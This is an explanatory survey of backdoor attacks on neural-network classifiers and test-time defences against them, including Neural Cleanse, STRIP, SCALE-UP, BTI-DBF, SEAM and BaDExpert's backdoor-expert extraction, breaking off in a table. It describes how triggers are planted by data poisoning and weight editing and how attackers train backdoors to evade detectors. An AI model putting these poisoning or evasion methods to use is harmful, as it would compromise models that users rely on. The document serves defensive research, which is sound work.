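# Detecting backdoor inputs at test time by extracting a network's backdoor behaviour

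## Backdoored networks and how a test-time detector is judged

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker implants in a neural network and that appears only when an input carries a trigger, a pattern or transformation the attacker chose in advance. A backdoored image classifier typically assigns any picture with the trigger (a triggered input) to a target class chosen by the attacker, whatever the picture shows. It labels pictures without the trigger (clean inputs) much as an honestly trained network would. Accuracy on held-out examples, the usual check on a classifier, therefore cannot reveal a backdoor when none of those examples carries the trigger. A test-time detector screens each input while the network is in use, and is meant to reject triggered inputs and accept clean ones.

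### How a backdoor gets in

The standard example of a backdoored network comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a classifier that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu et al. planted the backdoor by data poisoning. They superimposed a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on training images of stop signs, relabelled the altered copies as speed limits and added them to the training data. The backdoored network scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, and classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed limits. With a flower as the trigger, the backdoored network did marginally better on clean images than the one without a backdoor. Gu et al. then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit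 with 95% confidence.

An attacker needs very little access to poison a model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who has seen neither the face-recognition model nor its training data and can only add pictures to the training set. About 50 poisoned pictures among some 600,000 were enough to make the model assign the target identity to more than 90% of faces with the trigger.

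An attacker with more access can edit the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a network computes, without changing the training data. The attacks that *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses to test its detector include one that replaces a small part of a finished, honest model with a ready-made backdoor subnetwork. A user may also download a tampered model from a supplier and adapt it to a new task. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layers of a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in the layers they did not retrain. The new model's accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while the accuracy of an honest model retrained the same way fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

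The attacker knows the trigger and the target class and may have run the whole training process, but does not see the user's private validation examples and cannot control what the user does with the model afterwards. In the setting of Xie and colleagues, the defender has the finished model but no record of how it was made, and does not know whether there is a trigger or what it looks like. The defender also has a reserved clean set, a small collection of trusted, correctly labelled examples. Xie and colleagues allow 2,000 examples for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They suggest taking the examples from the test data that usually accompany a model, photographing new ones in a secure setting, or checking incoming pictures by hand.

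### Four defensive tasks

Work on backdoor defence covers four tasks. Cleaning the training data means finding and discarding poisoned examples before the network learns from them. Diagnosis means deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and repair means changing its weights to remove one. Rejection leaves the model unchanged and screens inputs as they arrive.

A defender who has only the finished model cannot clean the training data. Xian, Wang and colleagues point out in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* that data cleaners also have both clean and poisoned examples to compare. The defender can still diagnose or repair the model, but a diagnosis only indicates whether the model as a whole is backdoored, and provides no way to keep using it if it is. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Xie and colleagues, a repair method that retrains the network against a fine-tuned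 copy of itself cut the average success rate of twelve attacks to 6.7%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.2 points. Another, based on trigger inversion (reconstructing a trigger by searching for a small input change that forces one class), lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points but left attacks succeeding 29.6% of the time.

When the training data is gone, rejection has an advantage over the other tasks. The attacker must submit a triggered input to use the backdoor, so the defender receives the trigger, even without knowing it. But rejection leaves the backdoor in the model, and a rejected user gets no answer because a detector does not recover the true class.

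### Kinds of trigger

How hard the screening is depends a good deal on the trigger. Five terms recur in the experiments:

- A patch is a small fixed pattern in one part of the picture, like the yellow square on the stop sign.
- A blended image is a second picture laid faintly over the whole input. Chen and colleagues compute it as αk + (1 − α)x, where x is the input, k the trigger picture (a Hello Kitty cartoon, for instance) and α the strength of the blend.
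- Warping bends the picture slightly and smoothly and pastes nothing onto it. *WaNet* (2021) introduced this trigger, which people have trouble noticing.
- An input-specific trigger differs from picture to picture. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator whose trigger for one picture does not work on another; Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, encode a short string into each picture as invisible noise.
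- Clean-label poisoning describes the training data and can go with various triggers. The attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label looks right.

Label-consistent attacks address a practical weakness of ordinary poisoning. As *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains, a person who looks through the data is likely to notice a stop sign with a speed-limit label. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) instead distorts pictures from the target class a little before adding the trigger. The distortion makes their normal content harder to learn, so the trigger becomes the easier cue.

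### Measuring the two errors

Two figures describe a backdoored network on its own. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class, excluding inputs that truly belong to that class.

Adding a detector changes both. Write M for the network, T(x) for the picture x with the trigger, t for the target class, and D for a detector that returns 1 to reject and 0 to accept. Xie and colleagues then define:

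- clean accuracy = P[M(x) = y and D(x) = 0], where y is the true class
- attack success rate = P[M(T(x)) = t and D(T(x)) = 0]

A clean image that the detector rejects counts as an error even if the network classified it correctly. An attack succeeds only if it causes the network to misclassify the input and the detector to accept it. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects.

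Most detectors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. The choice of threshold trades false alarms on clean inputs against missed backdoor inputs. In the following example, which uses invented scores, a higher score is more suspicious, and the detector rejects any input that scores at or above the threshold. Five clean signs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. Five stop signs with the sticker score 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. The network misclassifies the clean sign that scores 0.10 and gives all five stickered signs the target class.

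| Threshold | Clean signs rejected | False-positive rate | Clean accuracy | Stickered signs let through | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 60% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.65 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 80% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

No threshold classifies every sign correctly, because the clean sign at 0.60 looks more suspicious than two of the stickered ones. AUROC measures how well a detector separates the two groups without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Here the detector correctly orders 22 of the 25 triggered-clean pairs, so its AUROC is 88%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

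AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make them look more useful than they are. Triggered inputs are presumably rare, and the false-positive rate applies to all the clean ones. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a detector that catches every triggered input at a false-positive rate of 1% will also reject about a hundred clean inputs for each triggered one.

The defender also has to set the threshold without having seen a triggered input. Xian and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the same distribution as the clean data, and the alternative is only that it does not, because the defender does not know the distribution of triggered inputs. Under these conditions, the defender can guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate, but cannot guarantee a detection rate without assuming something about the trigger.

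Their rule scores n reserved clean examples and sets the threshold at the 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/2n) quantile of those scores. This keeps the false-positive rate below α with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 examples and δ at 5%, the square-root term is about 0.043, so guaranteeing a false-positive rate of 5% requires a threshold near the 99.3rd percentile of the clean scores. The same 1,000 examples cannot guarantee a rate of 1%, because the square-root term exceeds 0.01; a 1% guarantee would take more than 18,000 clean examples. The 1% rates common in this literature are therefore measurements on test data, and this rule cannot guarantee them from a small reserved set.

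### Detectors that extract nothing

Three detectors serve as the usual comparisons. Each disturbs the input or the network and checks whether the prediction holds suspiciously steady.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, disturb the input by blending it with other pictures. A clean photograph of a dog, mixed with a hundred different clean pictures, produces confused predictions. If the dog carries a strong patch, the patch survives the mixing and the network keeps returning the target class with confidence. The score is the average entropy of the predictions:

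H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives class i on blend n. The detector rejects an input if its entropy H is low. The formula averages the uncertainty within each blend's prediction rather than comparing labels across blends. To set the threshold, the defender measures H on clean pictures, fits a normal curve and picks the percentile that matches the false-positive rate they will accept.

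On CIFAR-10, with one small and one large trigger, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, lowering the false-positive rate from 3% to 2% to 1% raised the share of missed triggered pictures from 0.75% to 1.1% to 1.85%. Gao and colleagues write that a 1% false-positive rate always kept misses below 1%, but their own figure for this trigger is 1.85%.

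STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any picture and dominates the rest of its content. Gao and colleagues tried a backdoor that worked on only seven of the ten classes, and concluded that a defender with no triggered examples would probably fail to detect it. Fainter triggers are even harder for STRIP to detect. In tests by Xie and colleagues, its AUROC was 99.1% when the trigger was a patch but 47.1%, slightly below chance, when it was a blended image.

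*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) needs only the predicted label, so it suits a user who can only query a model over the internet. It makes five brighter copies of an input by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum. It then measures what fraction of the copies keep the original label, and rejects the input if that fraction is high. With five copies the score can take only six values, so the threshold can be adjusted only coarsely. Xie and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.5, the method reduced clean accuracy by 15.7 points on average.

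Guo and colleagues prove that triggered pictures keep their label under this scaling, but the proof replaces the network with a simpler kernel model and takes the limit where there are as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Several of the attacks that Xie and colleagues tested poison only 0.3% of the data. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments, and their results differ widely for warping attacks. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 97.1% for a patch and 91.8% for warping, without using any clean data. Xie and colleagues got 96.4% for the patch but 66.3% for warping.

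*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) attributes failures of detection by brightening the input to the upper limit on pixel values. Black and white pixels do not change when multiplied, so a clean picture made mostly of them keeps its label. Brightening can also turn the area around a white patch white, which hides the patch. IBD-PSC instead leaves the picture unchanged and amplifies the network. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through using learned gains and offsets. IBD-PSC multiplies these parameters by 1.5, starting at the last such layer and working backwards until the network misclassifies more than 60% of the reserved clean examples. It then builds five amplified versions, each reaching one layer further back, and averages the confidence they give to the label that the original network chose. It rejects the input if the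 average is above 0.9. The defender needs full access to the weights and a network with batch-normalisation layers.

Hou and colleagues ran the three methods against the same CIFAR-10 attacks, with these AUROCs:

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.1% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Blended image | 45.3% | 64.4% | 99.8% |
| Warping | 46.9% | 67.2% | 98.4% |
| Input-specific (Nguyen and Tran) | 96.2% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
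| Input-specific (Li and colleagues) | 36.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

IBD-PSC looks nearly perfect by this measure, but it can reject clean pictures from the target class far more often than clean pictures from other classes. Under warping it rejected 69.2% of clean target-class pictures and 8.2% of the others, even though its AUROC was 98.4%. Under the patch attack the rates were only 0.2% and 1.9%. SCALE-UP has the same problem in a worse form, rejecting 72.7% of clean target-class pictures and 29.0% of the others under the patch attack.

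A theorem in the same work may explain this. Under certain assumptions about the network's internal features, enough amplification pushes every input towards the target class. The prediction for a clean image that already belongs to that class therefore stays the same, just as it does for a triggered image.

An attacker can also train away the steadiness of a backdoor's predictions. Guo and colleagues built a backdoor whose triggered pictures return to their original label when brightened, and the AUROC of SCALE-UP fell to 46.7%. But this change also made the backdoor fail under small random noise.

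### The separability assumption

In backdoor extraction, the defender isolates the implanted behaviour from the network's ability to do its normal task, then checks each input against the result. That result may be a reconstructed trigger, a direction in the weights, or a second model. One such model is the "backdoor expert" of Xie and colleagues, a copy of the suspect network that has lost its ability to do the normal task but kept the backdoor.

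All of this requires that the backdoor and the network's normal skill can be separated, so that either can be removed or set aside while the other still works. Gu and colleagues describe the ideal backdoor as two networks, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the sticker, with a final layer that picks between their answers. A real attacker usually has to fit both jobs into a single set of weights, in an architecture the user chose, where they may or may not stay separate.

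Gu and colleagues found early evidence that a backdoor can be partly separated from a network's normal behaviour. In one of their road-sign networks, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only when the trigger was present. But they also built a digit classifier in which the trigger turns every digit into the next one up, so that a 3 is labelled 4. That network has to recognise the 3 before it can give the wrong label, so a defender who removes its ability to recognise digits will also damage the backdoor. Its first layer still had filters devoted to the trigger, so detecting the trigger was at least partly separable from recognising digits, even though choosing the false label was not.

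## Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger to build a filter

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes an early form of backdoor extraction that reconstructs the trigger and then checks new inputs for its effect. The defender needs the trained network and a reserved set of clean inputs. They first search for a trigger, and this search also shows whether the network has a backdoor and which class it targets. They then use the reconstructed trigger to find the neurons involved in the backdoor, and reject inputs that strongly activate those neurons.

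### Searching for a trigger

It normally takes a large change to make a network classify every picture as a speed limit sign, but in a network with a backdoor to that class, the change need be no larger than the trigger. For each class, Wang and colleagues look for the smallest change that sends clean pictures of all kinds to that class. They then check whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest.

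They write a picture with a candidate trigger as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where Δ is a pattern of colours the size of the picture and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. The same m and Δ apply to every picture. For each class t, the search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean pictures. The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the network f assigns x′ to class t. The second adds up the mask values, and so penalises triggers that cover much of the picture. The search adjusts the weight λ as it goes, so that the trigger moves more than 99% of the clean pictures to class t.

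This produces a trigger for every class, because a large enough change can force any label. The sign of a backdoor is an unusually small mask. Wang and colleagues take the median mask size across classes, then the median distance from that median (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD. They treat a class as a backdoor target if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

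Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 85. The median is 71 and the MAD is 7. The class with the size-12 mask has an index of 59 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 5.7. No other class has an index above 1.4.

Wang and colleagues tried the search on six backdoored networks. They poisoned four themselves, with a white square covering about 1% of the picture: one network for handwritten digits, one for German traffic signs and two for faces. The other two were face recognisers from the earlier Trojan Attack, whose trigger is designed to excite particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The search also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a face recogniser that covers 1,283 people.

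Searching that recogniser took 5.2 hours, at about 15 seconds per class. Stopping early on unpromising classes cut this to 1.3 hours. For the larger Trojan Attack networks, a full search could take 17 days.

Wang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, which they list as their first limitation. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) has since adapted the idea to text classifiers, using a large language model to generate triggers, and *InverTune* (2025) reconstructs triggers for models that match pictures with text. Both then repair the model rather than screen inputs. In TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the test rounds, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). It worked less well when several triggers led to the same class, or when a trigger resembled ordinary content.

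### From the trigger to a filter

The reconstructed trigger can look quite different from the original, so a filter that compares each new picture with the reconstruction could miss the real trigger. In the four networks that Wang and colleagues poisoned, the reconstruction appeared in the right place but was somewhat too small. In the Trojan Attack networks, it appeared in a different part of the picture and was less than a sixth of the true size. Adding the reconstruction to pictures still made every network assign more than 97.5% of them to the target class.

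The filter therefore compares activity inside the network:

1. The defender runs clean pictures through the network with and without the reconstructed trigger, and records the activations in the second-to-last layer.
2. They rank the neurons in that layer by how much the trigger raises their activation, and keep the top 1%.
3. They score each new input by the average activation of those neurons, and reject it if the score exceeds a threshold set on clean inputs.

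The attack still worked when Wang and colleagues kept only the selected one per cent of neurons (one or two in the face recogniser with 1,283 classes) and set the rest of the layer to zero. In the traffic-sign network, the selected neurons had an average activation of 43 on clean pictures, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the real one.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered inputs in each of the four poisoned networks. It missed 4.3% in one Trojan Attack network and 28.5% in the other, and far more at lower false-positive rates. This is probably because the top neurons for the real and reconstructed triggers matched poorly in the Trojan Attack networks. Wang and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons for each trigger, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The result was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the poisoned networks,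 but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan Attack networks.

Even the good results come with a high false-positive rate, and Wang and colleagues present the filter as a way to gain time while the defender repairs the network. Their best repair method fine-tunes the network for one pass on a tenth of the training data, adding the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images but keeping the correct labels. This reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in all six networks.

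The filter also works only if the search finds the target class. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the trigger, a white square on 32 × 32 pixel pictures of traffic signs, beyond 14 × 14 pixels, the mask for the target class was no longer unusually small. When nine squares in different positions all triggered the same class, a single search found only one of them. Three rounds of search and repair dealt with all nine, but Wang and colleagues do not report whether a filter built from one square would catch the other eight.

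### Comparing whole activation patterns

Averaging the activations of a few neurons discards most of the information in the layer. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) uses the full pattern of activations instead. Its detector starts from a target class t and an estimated trigger, which can come from Neural Cleanse or another inversion method. It examines only inputs that the network assigns to t.

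A picture in class t may really belong there, or it may be, say, a dog with a trigger. To tell these cases apart, the defender adds the estimated trigger to clean pictures from every other class and records the second-to-last layer. They fit a probability model (a mixture of Gaussians) to the activations for each of these classes, and another to clean pictures of class t. For a new input w, the detector then finds

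s = argmax_c P[f_L(w) | θ_c]

where f_L(w) is the input's activation pattern and θ_c describes the model fitted to class c. If s is t, the detector accepts the input. Otherwise it rejects the input and gives s as the probable true class. There is no threshold to choose, and a rejected user can at least get a guess at the right answer.

Li, Xiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clean pictures per class. They used three triggers, poisoning pictures from either one class or all nine non-target classes. They also ran the Neural Cleanse filter, choosing thresholds that gave a false-positive rate of about 5%. Their own detector rejected no clean pictures in any of these tests.

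| Trigger | Classes poisoned | Caught by Li, Xiang and colleagues | Caught by Neural Cleanse filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard over whole picture | One | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Faint chessboard over whole picture | Nine | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Single pixel | One | 98.1% | 80.9% |
| Single pixel | Nine | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| 3 × 3 white box | One | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| 3 × 3 white box | Nine | 99.9% | 86.4% |

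The zero is surprising, because a small white box is the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse was designed for. Li, Xiang and colleagues say that the filter is very sensitive to the choice of neurons and threshold. Their versions of rival methods may also have been unusually weak. For example, STRIP caught less than 1% of the white-box inputs in their tests, but did very well against a patch when Xie and colleagues tested it on the same dataset and network design.

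The detector correctly guessed the true class of 63% to 89% of triggered inputs. It wrongly rejected clean pictures more often on a face dataset with only five reserved pictures per person, where the rate was 14.3%. That rate was probably measured on very few pictures, since each person had only 15 left for testing.

These results also leave out the hardest step, because Li, Xiang and colleagues consider only cases in which an earlier method has already detected the backdoor and identified its target class. They also chose the inversion method to suit the trigger, although a real defender would not know which method to use. They used Neural Cleanse for the pixel and the box, and a search for faint additive patterns for the chessboard.

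### Triggers that cover the whole picture

Neural Cleanse can in principle represent a blended image. Setting every mask value to α and the pattern to the trigger picture gives the blending formula of Chen and colleagues. But the penalty on mask size makes such a trigger harder to find. A 3 × 3 patch has a mask size of 9, while a picture blended at 20% strength over 32 × 32 pixels has a mask size of about 205. That is slightly larger than the 14 × 14 square (196) at which the search began to fail on traffic signs.

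Warping is even harder to reconstruct because it moves pixels. The new colour at each point depends on the colours nearby, which differ from picture to picture, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce the effect. The search may still find another small change that activates the backdoor, but it is not guaranteed to.

Neural Cleanse was the inversion-based repair in the CIFAR-10 tests of Xie and colleagues, and its average result there hides enormous differences between triggers:

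| Trigger | Attack success before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 3.9% |
| Blended image | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| Faint stripes over whole picture (SIG, a clean-label attack) | 82.7% | 86.5% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 93.7% | 81.6% |
| Input-specific, from a generator | 99.1% | 6.7% |
| Input-specific, invisible noise | 99.9% | 1.7% |

Xie and colleagues did not test the Neural Cleanse filter here, so the table gives no detection rates for it. The filter would probably perform poorly too, since it selects its neurons using the same reconstructed trigger. But a reconstruction that is too poor for repair can still activate some of the right neurons, so the filter would need to be tested directly.

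A successful repair also does not prove that the search recovered the trigger. Like warping, the two input-specific triggers do not fit the assumption of one fixed pattern, yet the repair nearly eliminated both. Much of that effect may have come from fine-tuning. When Wang, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the Trojan Attack networks on clean pictures alone, attack success fell to 10.9% in one and zero in the other.

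### Searching among the network's features

One response is to look at the network's internal features, where triggered pictures that look very different may have something in common. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), examined the last convolutional layer of several backdoored networks and found that a small group of neurons took similar values on most triggered inputs, whatever else the picture contained. In feature space, those inputs lie close to a hyperplane.

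FeatureRE trains a second network, F, to alter pictures so that the original network assigns them to a candidate class. F can alter a picture in any way, including by warping it, but must not change it too much. The selected neurons must take nearly the same values on all altered pictures and may make up only a small part of the layer (5% by default). If the recovered features send more than 80% of inputs to the candidate class, the defender concludes that the original network has a backdoor.

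Wang, Mei and colleagues tested FeatureRE on 20 CIFAR-10 networks with a warping backdoor and 20 clean ones, using ten clean pictures per class. It identified 18 of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged one clean network. Two pixel-based searches, TABOR and K-arm, identified three and nine of the backdoored networks, respectively. *UNICORN* (2023) extended the search to several kinds of trigger space, including pixels and internal features.

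FeatureRE still assumes that the backdoor features vary independently of the normal ones. An attacker who controls training can undermine this assumption. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added a training penalty that tied the two kinds of features together, FeatureRE's accuracy in telling backdoored networks from clean ones fell from 98% to 65%. The penalty also reduced the network's clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4%.

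Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, argue that earlier methods start from the wrong end. The defender has no triggered inputs, but does have clean ones, so it should be easier to find the normal features first and treat what remains as the backdoor. Their method, BTI-DBF, splits the network into a part S_a that computes features and a part S_b that turns them into a label. It then looks for a mask m over the features that minimises

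L(S_b(S_a(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(S_b(S_a(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

where L is the classification loss, y is the correct label and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its mask value. With a good mask, the selected features suffice to classify clean pictures and the remaining ones give wrong answers. A generator then learns to make small changes to pictures that leave the selected features alone and alter the others as much as possible. Because this never requires guessing the target class, there is no search over classes. On CIFAR-10 it took about a minute, against more than 20 minutes for UNICORN.

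To check the reconstructions, Xu and colleagues fed them to the backdoored network and noted which class it chose most often. Over 50 trials with warping, this was the true target class 16% of the time for Neural Cleanse, 18% for FeatureRE and 100% for BTI-DBF. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. FeatureRE's low score is hard to reconcile with its original tests, where it identified 18 out of 20 networks, though recognising that a network has a backdoor is a different task from naming its target. In Xu and colleagues' tests, FeatureRE also worked well as a repair, reducing the success rate of the same kind of attack to 0.02%.

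BTI-DBF can also serve as a test-time detector. The defender trains another generator to undo the reconstructed trigger, runs each input through the network before and after this treatment, and rejects the input if the label changes. The detector caught 97.3% of triggered inputs under warping and between 88.5% and 99.0% under five other attacks. Xu and colleagues give no false-positive rate, but under warping it must have been at least 5.4%, because the treatment reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 94.5% to 89.1% and the detector rejects every picture whose label changes. That is no better than the false-positive rate at which Wang, Yao and colleagues ran their filter in 2019.

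The method can handle a backdoor that moves every class to the next one, a case that looked difficult for extraction. Treating the inputs kept the success rate of such attacks to at most 5.7%. But the method still needs full access to the network, a set of clean pictures (5% of the training set in the main tests) and a limit on how far the trigger may change a picture. It also needs normal and backdoor features to be separable, though even when Xu and colleagues trained a network whose backdoor features could also classify clean pictures, treating the inputs held attack success to 5.3%.

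Later tests were less favourable. *BAN* (2024) points out that nothing limits the size of the feature mask, so the search can select nearly every feature as normal and leave none for the backdoor. Adding a constraint on the mask corrected this. Triggers that cover the whole picture were harder to recover. In *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered a patch, but for a blended image it produced something quite unlike the real trigger. It also failed against the dense pattern introduced in *Checkerboard* (2026). Xu and colleagues had reported good results with both a blended trigger and a chessboard, so success seems to depend on details of the attack that a defender would not know. Xie and colleagues extract the backdoor as a second network, so they do not need to describe the trigger.

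## Fine-tuning on wrong labels: how the backdoor is separated from normal skill

Xie and colleagues make this second network, the backdoor expert, by training a copy of the suspect model a little further (fine-tuning it) on clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels.

Two earlier defences also train on wrong labels. Confusion training uses them to find poisoned examples in a training set, and SEAM uses them to make a model forget its backdoor. SEAM's success poses a problem for Xie and colleagues' method, because training that erases a backdoor cannot also extract it. The results probably differ because the two methods change the weights by different amounts.

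### Confusion training

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, use wrong labels to disrupt a network's normal skill while it goes on learning the backdoor from poisoned data. Their defender has the whole training set, poisoned examples included, and a reserved clean set of 2,000 pictures. The procedure is:

1. The defender trains a network on the poisoned dataset in the usual way.
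2. They draw one batch from that dataset and another from the reserved clean set, and give every reserved picture a random wrong label.
3. They take one gradient step, a small change to the weights that lowers the loss [ℓ(dataset batch) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(mislabelled batch)] / λ. With λ at 20, the mislabelled batch carries 95% of the weight.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have taken 6,000 steps, with new wrong labels each time.
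5. They flag every training example whose given label the network still predicts.

A clean picture of a dog in the dataset has the label "dog", but the mislabelled dog pictures train the network to give other answers. No mislabelled picture contains the trigger, so the wrong labels interfere much less with how the network classifies poisoned examples. The wrong labels have to keep changing because the network could memorise a fixed set. It would then also fit every example in the dataset, and all of them would look poisoned.

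The full method has six rounds. After each round the defender keeps only the examples with the lowest loss, and the last round uses 1% of the original data. Poisoned examples tend to have low loss, so their share grows as the dataset shrinks.

On CIFAR-10, confusion training caught 96.0% to 100% of the poisoned examples across eleven attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.5% of the clean ones. Networks retrained on the remaining data had attack success rates of at most 3.7%. With only 250 reserved pictures, the method still caught at least 84.3% of the poisoned examples, but in one attack it also flagged 21.4% of the clean ones. It worked well with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet121. Qi and colleagues attribute the failures to those two designs being harder to train.

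Confusion training also caught 86.6% of the poisoned examples from a backdoor that moves every class to the next one. This rate is lower than for the other attacks, but surprisingly high for a method that disrupts the recognition of content.

The poisoned examples stay in the training data throughout, so the network keeps relearning the backdoor. These results therefore do not show that a backdoor can survive wrong labels without those examples, and a defender who has only a finished model does not have them.

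### SEAM: forgetting both tasks and relearning one

*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) starts from a finished model. Its method, SEAM, repairs the model in a forgetting phase followed by a recovery phase.

In the forgetting phase, the defender trains the model on a few clean pictures, with new random wrong labels for each epoch (one pass through the pictures). They stop when the model's accuracy on those pictures falls below a threshold (20% for a ten-class problem). In the recovery phase, they train it on other clean pictures with correct labels until accuracy exceeds 97% of its original value. This restores the normal skill, ideally without restoring the backdoor.

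On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used 50 pictures for forgetting and 5,000 for recovery. They tested four network designs against two attacks. The attack success rate fell from almost 100% to between 1.2% and 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points.

SEAM also worked with much less data. In tests on thousands of models from the TrojAI competition, the defender had clean pictures or sentences equal to about 0.1% of each training set. Zhu and colleagues measured success as clean accuracy minus attack success rate, divided by the original clean accuracy. SEAM's average score was between 88% and 93% in the five rounds they tested, compared with 53% to 67% for Neural Cleanse. It took less than a minute per model.

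The backdoor may partly survive forgetting. When Zhu and colleagues compared the layers of a VGG-16 network before and after forgetting, the layers near the input had changed little and those near the output had changed most, so some of the network's ability to detect the trigger could remain. They also found that an attacker could restore the backdoor by getting triggered pictures into later fine-tuning data. Attack success returned to at least 89% once more than 4% of the 10,000 pictures carried the trigger. But 400 triggered pictures might also implant a backdoor in a network that never had one, and Zhu and colleagues report no comparison with such a network.

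The most important result for extraction comes from a small test of the forgetting phase alone. Zhu and colleagues took a VGG-16 network with 92% clean accuracy and a 99% attack success rate, and trained it for one epoch on 1,000 clean pictures. They did this ten times from the same starting point, with wrong labels on 100 pictures in the first run, 200 in the second, and so on up to all 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, clean accuracy and attack success both fell almost to zero. Attack success fell slightly faster, but a defender needs clean accuracy to fall faster to extract a backdoor.

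### Extracting the backdoor expert

The extraction algorithm resembles SEAM's forgetting phase, but with small steps and an early stop. With the settings that Xie and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 and ResNet18, it runs as follows:

1. Copy the suspect model M and call the copy B. M itself does not change.
2. Take a random batch of 128 pictures X, with correct labels Y, from the reserved clean set.
3. Replace each label with that of the next class, Y′ = (Y + 1) mod C, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes numbered from 0 to 9, a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0.
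4. Compute the cross-entropy loss ℓ between B's outputs and Y′. This loss is low when B gives a high probability to the wrong label.
5. Change B's weights θ by a small step that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇ℓ, with the learning rate η at 0.0001.
6. Return to step 2 until B has seen all 2,000 reserved pictures once, then stop. B is now the backdoor expert.

One epoch takes 16 steps. The formula in step 5 is plain gradient descent, but Xie and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Adam typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, so the whole extraction shifts a weight by at most about 0.0016.

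The algorithm never uses the trigger or the target class. The wrong labels train B to avoid the target label only on pictures that truly belong to the target class. They don't push B away from that label in general, because pictures from the preceding class now carry it.

Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning on wrong labels at a learning rate of 0.0001 lowered clean accuracy by about 50 points but barely changed the attack success rate across all twelve attacks in their main CIFAR-10 tests. They found the same pattern with a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, and with blended images on German traffic signs and on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

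They also tested the method on clean networks with a natural backdoor, a pattern that makes the network predict one class even though nobody planted it. The network learns such a pattern from ordinary training data, so one would expect it to be hard to separate from the normal skill.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
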